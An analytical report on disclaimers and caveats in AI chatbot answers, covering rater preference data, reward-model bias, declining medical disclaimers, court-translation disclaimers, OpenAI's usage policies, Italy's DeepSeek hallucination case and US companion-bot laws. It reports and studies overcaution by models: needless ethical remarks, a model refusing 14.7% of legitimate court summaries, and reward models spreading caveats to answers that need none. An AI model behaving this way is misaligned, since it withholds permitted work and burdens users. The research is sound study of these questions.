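*Relying on the Unreliable* found that texts expressing doubt did slightly worse than plain statements in preference comparisons. The researchers searched four datasets of these comparisons, from sources that included OpenAI and Anthropic, for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. If each comparison had one winner and one loser, about 47% of the doubtful texts won.

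Phrases expressing certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in losing texts (2.95%) than in winning ones (2.72%), and plain texts did best. The researchers concluded that raters were biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty.

This bias does not refute the blame hypothesis. "I'm not sure, maybe it's 1,200 milligrams" might reduce the blame on a company if the dose is wrong, but a rater who knows the right dose has good reason to prefer a definite correct answer, because it is more useful. Still, the comparisons show that a caveat can lower an answer's score, so an assistant trained on them would not necessarily learn to add every kind of caveat.

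### How datasets differ

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits people favor when comparing answers in several datasets. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick the answer in each pair that had more of a trait, such as confidence, and then compared its picks with the human choices. Their measure, called strength, runs from -1 to 1 and is positive if people tend to choose the answer with more of the trait.

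One dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024, admitting limits or uncertainty and refusing to answer each had a strength of -0.05, an avoidant tone had -0.07, and confident statements had 0.10. The last figure seems to conflict with the finding that phrases of certainty did slightly worse than plain text, probably because a model comparing two answers can count a plain statement as confident even if it contains no phrase like "I'm sure".

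Findeis and colleagues calculate a trait's strength by multiplying its agreement with the votes by the share of comparisons in which the trait separates the two answers. A strength of -0.05 can therefore reflect a heavy penalty if the trait rarely separates them. If one answer was more of a refusal in every comparison, -0.05 would mean that this answer won 47.5% of the time. If this happened in only 10% of comparisons, it would have won just 25% of those. Refusals are probably much closer to the second case.

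The table brings these results together. They use different units, so only their direction is comparable.

| Language in the answer | Source | Relationship with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and "as an AI" phrases, counted together | Chen and colleagues | 2.14 points lower per standard deviation |
| Safety warnings and ethical remarks, counted together | Chen and colleagues | No clear relationship |
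| Refusals | Findeis and colleagues | Strength of -0.05 |
| Admissions of limits or uncertainty | Findeis and colleagues | Strength of -0.05 |
| Expressions of doubt | *Relying on the Unreliable* | 4.47% of winning texts, 5.02% of losing texts |

None of these rows isolates safety warnings, the kind of caveat that the hypothesis is mainly about.

Experts, non-experts and the model GPT-4 Turbo rewarded similar traits when they judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers for a dataset called MultiPref. The experts did so least strongly and the model most strongly. For verbosity, the strength was about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The raters differed most on length, formatting and formal language, and by at most 0.06 on traits such as admitting uncertainty.

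The purpose of a comparison may matter more. Apologetic refusals did badly in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, but *UNMASK* found that such refusals were almost always the preferred answer in comparisons about safety. This resembles the predicted gap between harmlessness and overall preference, but blame isn't needed to explain it, because refusing to explain how to make a weapon is safer than explaining it.

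### What model judges look for

A model judge's instructions can ask for caveats, so the judge can reward them without considering accidents or blame. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos et al., 2025) includes the full instructions for ten judges, each of which scores one quality of an answer from 0 to 4.

One harmlessness judge uses a rubric that lists "relevant and clear disclaimers where necessary" as one feature of answers scoring 3.0 to 3.9. The rubric assigns 2.0 to 2.9 to excessive apologies, repeated quoting of company policy, and vague safety advice, such as "be careful" without specifics. It assigns 1.0 to 1.9 to borderline medical or legal statements that lack necessary disclaimers.

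Under these instructions, the warning about warfarin should score better than a general reminder that drugs can be dangerous. A written rubric can draw a judge's attention to a caveat's quality even when there is no second answer to compare. But the judge must also choose the lower score when it is unsure how severe a problem is. That could favour a caveat of doubtful value over none, since leaving out a necessary disclaimer is a serious fault on this scale and adding a needless one isn't mentioned.

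Other judges on the panel could reward the same caveat again. The honesty judge gives credit for phrases such as "as a language model", which belong to a category that PRISM participants scored lower. The helpfulness judge counts important caveats as part of a complete answer. Only the conciseness judge has a clear reason to mark down a caveat that adds nothing.

Whether these scores affect training depends on how a developer combines them. Sprejer and colleagues trained a small model to predict overall preference from the ten scores. Truthfulness and following instructions were among the most important scores for this prediction, and honesty and harmlessness were among the least. This fits the idea that caveats affect harmlessness scores more than preference. However, the preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a parent and a lawyer, so the result is weak evidence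 of what people prefer. The researchers also did not test how adding a caveat to an answer changed any judge's score.

Model judges and users seem to disagree about some refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the votes of Chatbot Arena users with the verdicts of two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The judges rated ethical refusals, which cite a moral concern or possible harm, significantly more favourably than users did. The study found no such gap for technical refusals, such as when a chatbot explains that it lacks current data.

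A company that used these judges instead of users to score answers might therefore train its assistant to refuse more often on ethical grounds. The assistant might also add more ethical remarks and safety warnings if the judges give higher scores to moral or cautious wording itself. But the judges may score refusals higher only because they treat refusing as the right response to a harmful request, in which case they would have no reason to favour a caveat in an ordinary answer about painkillers.

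### How a small preference becomes a score

A modest preference for caveats could still affect an assistant's behaviour. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe the standard way to turn comparisons into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If a reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

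The predicted chance that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% for an answer that leads by one point.

Suppose an answer with a caveat wins 55% of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer that has none. The odds in its favour are 55 to 45, or 1.22. A reward model that fits these comparisons will give the caveat a bonus of about 0.20, the natural logarithm of those odds. The bonus is the same whether raters liked the caveat because it informs readers, reduces blame or sounds professional.

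A bonus of 0.20 for a caveat will not make up for a bad answer, but an assistant can get it just by adding a sentence. That is easier than giving better advice, which takes knowledge and reasoning.

How much a bonus for caveats changes an assistant's answers depends partly on the other penalties and rewards in training. In methods like the one Ouyang and colleagues used, the assistant also loses reward if it drifts too far from the model it started as. In theory, if this penalty has a weight of 0.1, a bonus of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a caveat by e², or about 7.4. An assistant that started with caveats in 10% of its answers would end up with them in about 45%. With a weight of 1, the share would rise only to about 12%. Real training rarely reaches this theoretical end point, so the percentages illustrate how strongly a small bonus can act and are not forecasts for any company's assistant.

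### How the bonus spreads to answers that need no caveat

Raters may want caveats only where there is a real danger. In another invented example, a quarter of the comparisons involve a hidden hazard, and raters prefer the answer with the caveat in 70% of those. In the rest, which include requests for poems and recipes, they prefer it in 50%. The overall figure is again 55%.

A reward model that detects hazards would give the caveat a bonus of about 0.85 for risky questions and none for poems. A reward model that learned only that answers with caveats do better on average would give a bonus of 0.20 everywhere. An assistant trained with the second model could then add a safety notice to a poem, although raters never preferred one there.

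A reward model can make this error because it learns which answer won but not why. Oprea and Bâra point out that each comparison reduces a judgement about helpfulness, correctness, safety and politeness to a single signal, from which a model may learn superficial patterns, such as favouring long or polite answers. If answers in the training data hardly ever lose because of a needless caveat, nothing teaches the model to tell useful caveats from useless ones.

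A reward model can in principle avoid this error by learning that a warning is valuable in an answer about medicines and worthless in one about poetry, if it is trained on enough examples of both. Oprea and Bâra trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and added information about each answer, such as its length and whether it was a refusal. They report that these features had weak effects individually but influenced the models in combination.

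Some evidence suggests that a reward model can have a much stronger bias than the people whose choices it learned from. The paper that reported the Marvin experiment also tested a public reward model trained on the four datasets in which doubt did slightly worse. On questions about capital cities, the model's scores averaged 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for confident ones and -1.86 for doubtful ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful replies means that the plain reply should win more than 99% of the time, whereas doubtful texts in the human comparisons lost only slightly more often than they won.

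The two figures are not directly comparable, because the datasets are mostly longer texts in which a phrase expressing doubt is a minor detail, whereas it makes up much of a short reply about a capital. A definite answer to such a question is also usually better. Still, the gap suggests that a slight preference among raters may not stay slight once a reward model has learned it. Here the bias was against caveats. A bias in favour of them could grow in the same way, but no study appears to have measured this for safety warnings.

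### The missing experiment

To test the blame hypothesis, researchers could give raters the three ibuprofen answers from the proposed experiment on blame after an accident, which are identical except for the caveat (none, a general notice or the warfarin warning). A fourth version would add an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the warning, such as one about how pharmacies package the tablets, to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of length. A second set of answers would involve an obvious danger, such as cutting vegetables with a sharp knife. Some raters would see one version at a time and others would compare two.

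Three groups of raters would each answer a different question about these versions. One group would estimate how likely the answer is to lead to an injury. Another would rate how much the company and the user would each be to blame if somebody were hurt, and the third would choose the answer they preferred. Asking the same people all three questions would be cheaper, but the question about blame could make them think about blame when they otherwise wouldn't.

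A caveat might lower both harmfulness and blame ratings simply because raters believe it prevents injuries. The researchers could test for this by telling half of the raters that the caveat sits behind a link that almost no user opens. Such a caveat can't inform many people, though the company could still point to it after an accident. If these raters still judged the answer less likely to injure someone than the version with no caveat, they would be crediting the caveat with something other than informing users. If they also blamed the company less, that would be the first direct support for the blame hypothesis.

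Raters' answers to such questions can be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed PRISM and another dataset and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing them also shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment should therefore show raters some answers twice, on different days, to check whether their ratings are stable.

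Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater can be perfectly consistent while applying a different meaning from the one the researchers intended, so repeating the questions will not reveal whether raters understand "harmful" in the same way. One rater might call an answer harmful because it is likely to injure somebody, and another because the company should not have given it. The second rater's score would then include a judgment about blame. Asking how likely an answer is to cause injury is clearer than asking for a harmlessness score, and comparing the two wordings would show how much the usual harmlessness wording leads raters to think about blame.

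The experiment would need about 800 independent comparisons for each kind of caveat to have an 80% chance of detecting that a caveat wins 55% of comparisons rather than 50%. The actual number would be higher because several judgements from the same rater are not fully independent.

Model judges could score the same answers with little extra work. The researchers could also train a reward model on the human comparisons and then test it on poems and recipes with and without a medical warning attached. If the reward model scored the versions with the warning higher, that would be direct evidence that training can spread caveats to answers that don't need them.

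## The decline of medical disclaimers in AI answers, 2022 to 2025

Disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put the same questions to older and newer models. A model from 2022 added a medical disclaimer to 26.3% of its answers, while models from 2025 added one to 0.97%. This decline suggests that raters and model judges don't reward caveats of every kind, since newer chatbots should then add more of them.

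The decline helps test the claim that disclaimers exist to protect the company. Patients increasingly take their symptoms and test results to chatbots, so a company that relied on disclaimers for protection had more and more reason to keep them.

### What counted as a disclaimer

The researchers collected 500 questions that people commonly type into search engines and symptom checkers, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety and drug interactions, mental health, and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, each with a simple question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?"

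The researchers submitted every question and image to each model three times between February and April 2025. The years in their results are therefore the years companies released the models, not the years the models answered. Companies sometimes update a model after release, so the 2022 model may have answered differently when it was new.

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They searched by computer for phrases such as "I am an AI" and also reviewed answers by hand. They left out advice to see a doctor because it is not a statement about the model's limits.

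This definition also excludes warnings about particular dangers, such as the caveat about ibuprofen and warfarin, even though that caveat tells the user what she needs to know. The study therefore can't show whether chatbots now warn less about real dangers.

### Rates by year, company and topic

The table gives the results for the 500 questions.

| Year of release | Models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Model with the highest share |
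|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | GPT-4, 16.5% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 57.2% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.1% |

The researchers estimated that the disclaimer rate fell by 8.1 percentage points a year, but they fitted a straight line to only four yearly averages, the first of which covers a single model. The 2024 average also depends heavily on one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. If all nine models count equally, as they do in the 2023 and 2025 averages, the other eight had an average disclaimer rate of about 1.3%. Most companies' models had therefore nearly stopped adding disclaimers to these answers by 2024, and Google's did the same a year later.

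The preprint gives average disclaimer rates for images of 19.6% in 2023 and 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not fit the results for individual models. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 added no disclaimers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet added them only to answers about skin, at a rate of 3.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin. A simple average of the four models is about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 20%, close to the published figure. The rate for images therefore probably halved rather than falling almost to zero.

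Across three versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2024, the share of mammogram answers with a disclaimer fell from 11.7% for the May version to 1.7% for the August version and zero for the November version.

Disclaimers were also much more common on some topics than others. Across all models, the rates were 14.1% for symptoms and treatment, 12.6% for mental health, 5.2% for test results, 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for medication. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication and drug interactions. Models added disclaimers to answers about images more often when the image showed something serious, such as pneumonia or a malignant growth.

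### Models still recommend seeing a doctor

No later study appears to have repeated this count with newer models. The closest is *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* by Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), who did count advice to see a doctor. They took 227 messages about undiagnosed symptoms that patients had sent to doctors online, and submitted them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025.

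They graded each of the 908 answers on a five-step scale, from lowest to highest: no caveat, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persisted or got worse, advice to see one in any case, and advice to see one urgently. Each answer received the highest grade any part of it earned.

About 97% of the answers included some advice to see a professional, and fewer than 1% had neither advice nor a disclaimer. The advice was firmer when the symptoms were more alarming. For the 40 most urgent messages, no model failed more than twice to recommend a doctor outright.

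Both studies included Grok 3. It added no disclaimers to its answers to the 500 questions, yet 89% of its answers to the patients' messages recommended seeing a doctor, either outright or urgently. The messages came from people describing their own symptoms, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a chatbot can stop disclaiming medical expertise and continue to refer people to doctors.

The scale recorded only the strongest statement in each answer, so it didn't measure how many answers also contained a disclaimer. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, but its grades showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of two doctors on a sample. The researchers did not check whether the medical advice was correct.

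A recommendation to see a doctor is more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the user something to do. But if nearly every answer includes one, it does little to help users tell serious problems from minor ones. The researchers judged that online advice would be enough at first for about a third of the messages, but most of GPT-4o's answers to those messages still recommended outright that the user see a doctor. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that such cautious advice could burden health services.

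### Did the disclaimers exist to protect the company?

Companies dropped the sentence "I am an AI and not a doctor" while their models' answers still included advice to see a doctor. The sentence tells most users nothing new, but a company could quote it in its defence after an accident. If companies had added caveats mainly to protect themselves, they would probably have been slow to drop this one.

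The differences between topics also fit the claim badly. A wrong answer about a drug interaction can kill someone, yet even GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never added a disclaimer to answers on that topic. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies may have concentrated on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimated their liability for mistakes about drugs and tests.

This evidence counts only against a simple version of the claim. Advice to see a doctor can also protect a company. In the weight-loss story that Nguyen and colleagues gave to mock jurors, one participant assigned all the fault to the victim because the AI system had recommended seeing a doctor. Companies may have kept the caveat that protects them better, or they may have wanted something else more than protection.

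The lost disclaimers may have been useful to readers. Reis and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bickmore and colleagues in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. If ordinary users respond the same way, some of them lost a prompt to contact one.

### Better answers and users' trust

Disclaimers may have declined because newer models give better answers and so need fewer of them. Among the models that interpreted images, those with more accurate diagnoses added fewer disclaimers (a correlation of -0.64). The relationship was strongest for mammograms, at -0.70, and not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin images.

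However, newer models tend to be more accurate and to add fewer disclaimers, which would produce this correlation even if neither trend caused the other. A better test would be whether a given model adds disclaimers to the answers it is most likely to get wrong, as the imaginary assistant Marvin did in the most successful version of the trivia game. Sharma and colleagues did not report this, and they measured accuracy only for images. They also object that even a very accurate chatbot is no substitute for a doctor.

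Competition may also explain the decline, since a chatbot that keeps repeating that it is unqualified may seem less impressive than a rival that simply answers. Sharma and colleagues suspect that companies put fluency and engagement ahead of disclaimers, but have no direct evidence. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab has warned that without disclaimers users may trust health information too easily, but this isn't evidence that companies intended that effect.

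The ChatAI experiment also raises doubt about this explanation. Its disclaimer barely changed how much people trusted the chatbot, so companies might have gained little trust by removing theirs. A more plausible commercial reason is that disclaimers annoyed users, since people in PRISM gave lower scores to answers with refusals or "as an AI" phrases.

### Training against needless caveats

If users and raters dislike stock phrases, training a model on their choices could remove its disclaimers without anyone at the company deciding to do so. Competition and training would then be parts of the same explanation. The rapid change between versions of GPT-4o is consistent with a change in training, but Sharma and colleagues had no access to the companies' methods and could not connect the decline to any particular update.

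The apology in refusals, another stock phrase, has declined in much the same way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0 to 4%. The researchers do not know whether the companies intended this or it was a side effect of other training.

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries, including of criminal rulings that describe violence and sexual abuse. Some models add remarks about how disturbing the text is. Court staff find these remarks distracting and may see them as an attempt to influence their view of a case.

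Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked five models to translate and summarise 100 passages from court rulings in German, French, Italian and English. They made 5,200 requests, each repeated three times. A majority vote of three model judges determined whether each answer contained a disclaimer.

| Model | Disclaimers in summaries | Disclaimers in translations |
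|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.2% | 26.5% |

These disclaimers concern a text's content, not the model's qualifications, so their rates can't be used to extend the medical figures to 2026. They do show that newer models don't always add fewer caveats, since Google's Gemma 4 was the newest of the five. A model that adds no disclaimers doesn't always comply with more requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS added none but refused to write 14.7% of the summaries.

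The output language made a large difference even though the passages were the same. Apertus added disclaimers to 20.4% of its translations into English and 2.3% of those into Italian. Gemma added them to 41.2% and 20.2%. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute such gaps to uneven safety training across languages. That seems more likely than a deliberate policy to protect the company, because a company would have little reason to warn English readers much more often than Italian ones about the same crime.

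Training is the best supported of these explanations, but the evidence is indirect. None of the studies compared the same model before and after training that targeted only disclaimers.

### Terms of use and page footers

A company could also drop disclaimers from its answers because its legal terms protect it instead. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) tell users not to rely on output "as a substitute for professional advice", which is very close to the disclaimer its models had stopped adding. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make customers "solely responsible" for how they use the output and for checking it.

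The timing does not suggest that protection moved from the answers to the terms of use. By May 2023, the ChatGPT user in *Walters* had already accepted terms with a passage on accuracy and seen a notice below the text box, yet GPT-4, also from 2023, still added disclaimers to 16.5% of its medical answers. The terms and notice may have made the disclaimers seem unnecessary. The *Walters* ruling can't have prompted the decline, since the judge issued it in May 2025, after Sharma and colleagues had finished their tests.

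Their figures also may not match what ordinary users saw, because they reached the models through APIs, the connections that software developers use, where ChatGPT's footer does not appear. A company can also give a model extra instructions in its own app, which can change how often the model adds caveats. In a small test by Wuhrmann and colleagues, Llama gave fewer disclaimers when an instruction explicitly permitted sensitive content. Someone using ChatGPT on a phone would therefore have seen the footer, and may also have seen more or fewer disclaimers in the answers than the study found.

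### OpenAI's October 2025 policy

OpenAI revised its rules on professional advice on 29 October 2025. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services to give people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved, and name law and medicine as examples. They also forbid customers to automate important medical and legal decisions without human review.

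OpenAI said its restriction on medical and legal advice was "not a new change to our terms" after many people thought ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. The January 2025 version of the terms had already restricted activities that could significantly affect people's safety, though in less specific language. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, wrote that the model's behaviour was unchanged. He said ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information.

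Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, object that OpenAI wants to avoid liability for bad advice while making money from the people who ask for it. They agree that nobody should use a chatbot for medical or legal advice. But they hold the companies accountable, because the companies design chatbots to imitate the language of doctors and lawyers while the industry promises to replace both professions.

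Some lawyers read the policy similarly. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), Brenda Leong describes the aim as overtly shifting as much responsibility as possible to the user. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's advice to businesses, treats the revision as an attempt to limit liability without changing how the tools work. OpenAI did not answer Bloomberg Government's question about its intent.

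It is uncertain whether the policy would succeed in court. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, thinks it makes malpractice claims harder, because they normally depend on an agreement to give professional advice. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, doubts anyone can yet tell whether the wording is a sufficient defence, but notes that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its terms.

Singhal responded to people who feared that ChatGPT would change, but not to the criticism about responsibility. If the rule is old and ChatGPT behaves as before, OpenAI has for some time prohibited a use that its product readily allows. Tesla similarly restricted Autosteer to highways in its manual but let drivers engage it elsewhere.

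A more favourable reading is that the rule was meant for businesses. A start-up that sells medical consultations written by ChatGPT, with no doctor involved, is providing tailored advice in a way that a person asking about her own back pain is not. The 2025 wording clearly covers the start-up, but it is unclear whether it also covers the patient.

A later revision supports this reading. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, again unless a professional is appropriately involved. They also forbid suggesting that the AI has professional credentials. A person who asks about her own symptoms no longer seems to break this rule, so OpenAI would find it harder to use the rule against her, but the new wording doesn't make OpenAI responsible for the answer she gets. OpenAI's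 summary of the revisions, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, doesn't mention the change in this rule.

### Refusals that put the blame on the user

A chatbot's words can also suggest who is at fault. Li and colleagues examined how 16 models refused requests, using 200 prompts that a safety classifier had labelled harmful. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the user had asked. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort these replies by the reason given. On a sample that people had also sorted, it chose the same reason about 94% of the time.

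| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals | Where it places responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% | The user |
| No reason | 23% | Not stated |
| The company's rules do not allow it | 6% | The company's rules |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% | The model |

The last column follows the researchers' interpretation, which draws on older theories of how people excuse or justify what they do. Most models relied mainly on ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its refusals. But GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, the earliest models in the main comparison, usually gave no reason.

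"Blame" is a strong word for some of these replies. One prompt asked where to stab a person to paralyse them, and it is fair for a refusal to call that wrong. The criticism is stronger for prompts about suicide and self-harm, because the person asking may already feel ashamed. About 40% of refusals to those prompts still described the request as wrong.

These refusals respond to a request rather than an injury, so they provide no evidence that disclaimers shift blame after harm. Li and colleagues analysed only what the models wrote. They did not test whether users felt blamed or whether other people would judge those users more harshly after reading the refusal.

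## Italy's DeepSeek case and laws that require AI warnings

Companies have mostly chosen the warnings on their own chatbots and can reword or drop them at will. Since 2025, some regulators and legislatures have limited that choice. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, got the Chinese developer DeepSeek to rewrite its notices about false answers. New York and California have passed laws that require a different kind of notice, telling users of companion chatbots that they are not talking to a person.

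### What AGCM found missing

AGCM opened its case on 2 April 2025. DeepSeek didn't confirm receiving the letter, so AGCM published the letter in June in its *Bollettino N. 23 del 16 giugno 2025* (2025). The only caution in DeepSeek's chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", and it appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. AGCM considered this too generic to make an average consumer understand that the chatbot might invent information. The home page, sign-up page and log-in page had no warning.

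DeepSeek admitted in its terms of use that answers might contain errors. To find this, a user had to scroll to the bottom of the home page, click a link under "Legal & Safety" and read the terms in English. In the same passage, DeepSeek told users not to treat answers as professional advice or as a basis for doing or not doing anything, and said the consequences of relying on them were to be "borne by you alone". A user who took this literally would have little reason to ask DeepSeek for advice. AGCM objected that hardly anyone would come across the admission of errors, but it did not object to the clause about responsibility.

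AGCM relied on Articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which prohibit unfair commercial practices, including leaving out information that consumers need to make a decision. Here the decision was whether to use DeepSeek rather than a competitor, which can count as a commercial decision under Italian case law even when the service is free. AGCM reasoned that without a proper warning, people would choose DeepSeek mistakenly believing they could fully rely on its answers, and might then rely on those answers to make decisions about their health, money or legal affairs.

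This duty applies before anything has gone wrong. AGCM did not have to find a user who had believed a false answer, whereas Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he could not show any harm.

### What DeepSeek promised

DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate invented answers and that its users already had enough information. It pointed to the notice below the text box and a similar one in answers to medical, legal and financial questions. It still offered commitments, which AGCM's *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (2025) reproduces with screenshots.

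The main warning is a permanent banner below the text box. Translated into English, it reads: "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." It appears in Italian whenever the user writes in Italian, and clicking it opens the terms of use. The same warning appears on the sign-up page before the registration button. Answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance end with a shorter notice that the answer comes from an AI and the user should check it. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms into Italian and show that version to anyone with an Italian internet address.

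DeepSeek also promised to train its staff in Italian consumer law and to reduce the number of invented answers. The technical measures include filtering poor material out of the training data, training on specially written questions and answers, and using a reward model that penalises invented information. DeepSeek describes several of these measures as things it had already done, so it is unclear how much new work it took on. It set no target for the error rate.

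AGCM (2025) accepted DeepSeek's commitments on 16 December 2025, made them binding, and closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures, which have no end date. If it doesn't comply, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated violations. AGCM can also reopen the case if DeepSeek breaks its commitments or the facts change.

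By 30 April 2026 AGCM had closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service Nova AI, also without finding an infringement. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), permanent warnings in Italian now appear below the companies' chat windows.

Italy's communications authority, AGCom, may still act against DeepSeek. It argued that the case belonged to it under the EU's Digital Services Act because the chatbot works as a kind of search engine. AGCM, the competition authority, disagreed, noting that DeepSeek answers from what it learned in training unless the user turns on the search function.

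### What AGCM thinks an informative warning needs

In its decision, AGCM explains why the new notices are better than the old ones. They are in the user's language, and their colour, font and size make them visible. Users see them before registering, throughout their use of the chatbot, and again at the end of answers on sensitive subjects. The old wording, "For reference only", left readers to work out what the problem was, while the new text mentions inaccuracies and includes a request to check. AGCM thought the word "always" made that request more effective.

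These are sensible criteria, and a user who doesn't read English learns more from an Italian notice. But the authority cites no test of whether people notice the banner, or whether it makes them more likely to doubt or check the answers. The banner is still a blanket disclaimer, very close to the one under ChatGPT, and in the German experiment with ChatAI a similar notice barely affected readers' trust. The notice on sensitive subjects is better timed, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular answer, such as a dose, is correct.

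AGCM considered the information measures sufficient on their own to resolve its complaint and welcomed the promise to reduce errors as an extra. This follows from the duty it invoked, which concerns what consumers know when they choose a service. A clear notice on an unchanged chatbot could therefore satisfy the Italian duty, though not necessarily the American rule on safer design.

The translated terms could also help DeepSeek. If the translation kept the clause that makes users alone responsible, Italians can now reach it with one click from the chat window. Some will be better informed before they rely on an answer, but others may open it only after a bad answer has hurt them and then give up, as many people did in the fine-print experiments. AGCM's decision does not settle whether a court would enforce the clause.

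### Notices that the user is talking to an AI

American legislatures have concentrated on companion chatbots, which can keep up a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve state laws by September 2026. All of them require providers to tell users they are communicating with an AI.

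Telling users that a chatbot is a machine is different from warning them that its answers may be wrong. People can trust a chatbot because it is a machine, as they trust a calculator, and they can become attached to it even if they doubt every fact it produces. DeepSeek's old notice shows that disclosing AI use does little to warn users about errors, since "AI-generated" was clear enough and AGCM still thought users would be misled about accuracy.

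The table compares DeepSeek's commitments with the first two American laws.

| | DeepSeek in Italy | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Answers come from an AI, may be inaccurate and need checking | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | The user is not communicating with a human |
| When adults see it | At sign-up, permanently in the chat, and after answers on sensitive subjects | If a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues |
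| Extra notices for minors | None | AI disclosure in every case, and a reminder every three hours that also suggests a break | None |
| Who can enforce it | AGCM | People injured by a violation | The state attorney general |

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) sets out New York's duty, which covers all users, whether or not anybody could mistake the chatbot for a person. An earlier version of California's bill would have done the same, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law limits the three-hour reminder to users the operator knows to be minors.

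A separate section of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is the closest the bill comes to requiring a warning of harm. A parent who reads this learns that there is some danger but not what it is. Neither law requires a general notice that a chatbot can get facts wrong, and California's excludes bots used only for customer service, such as the one that misinformed the Air Canada passenger.

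Besides notices, both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which includes referring them to a crisis service. Unlike a fixed label, the referral depends on what the user has written.

Several states also restrict what a chatbot may claim about itself. Tobey and colleagues report that some prohibit providers from letting a chatbot pass as a mental health professional, and that Colorado extends this to other licensed professionals, including lawyers and dietitians. Such a rule may reduce misplaced trust more than another disclaimer would, because it removes a false assurance that a disclaimer would have to counter.

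### What is in force in December 2026

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Hawaii's is also in force. The other nine laws that Tobey and colleagues count take effect in 2027.

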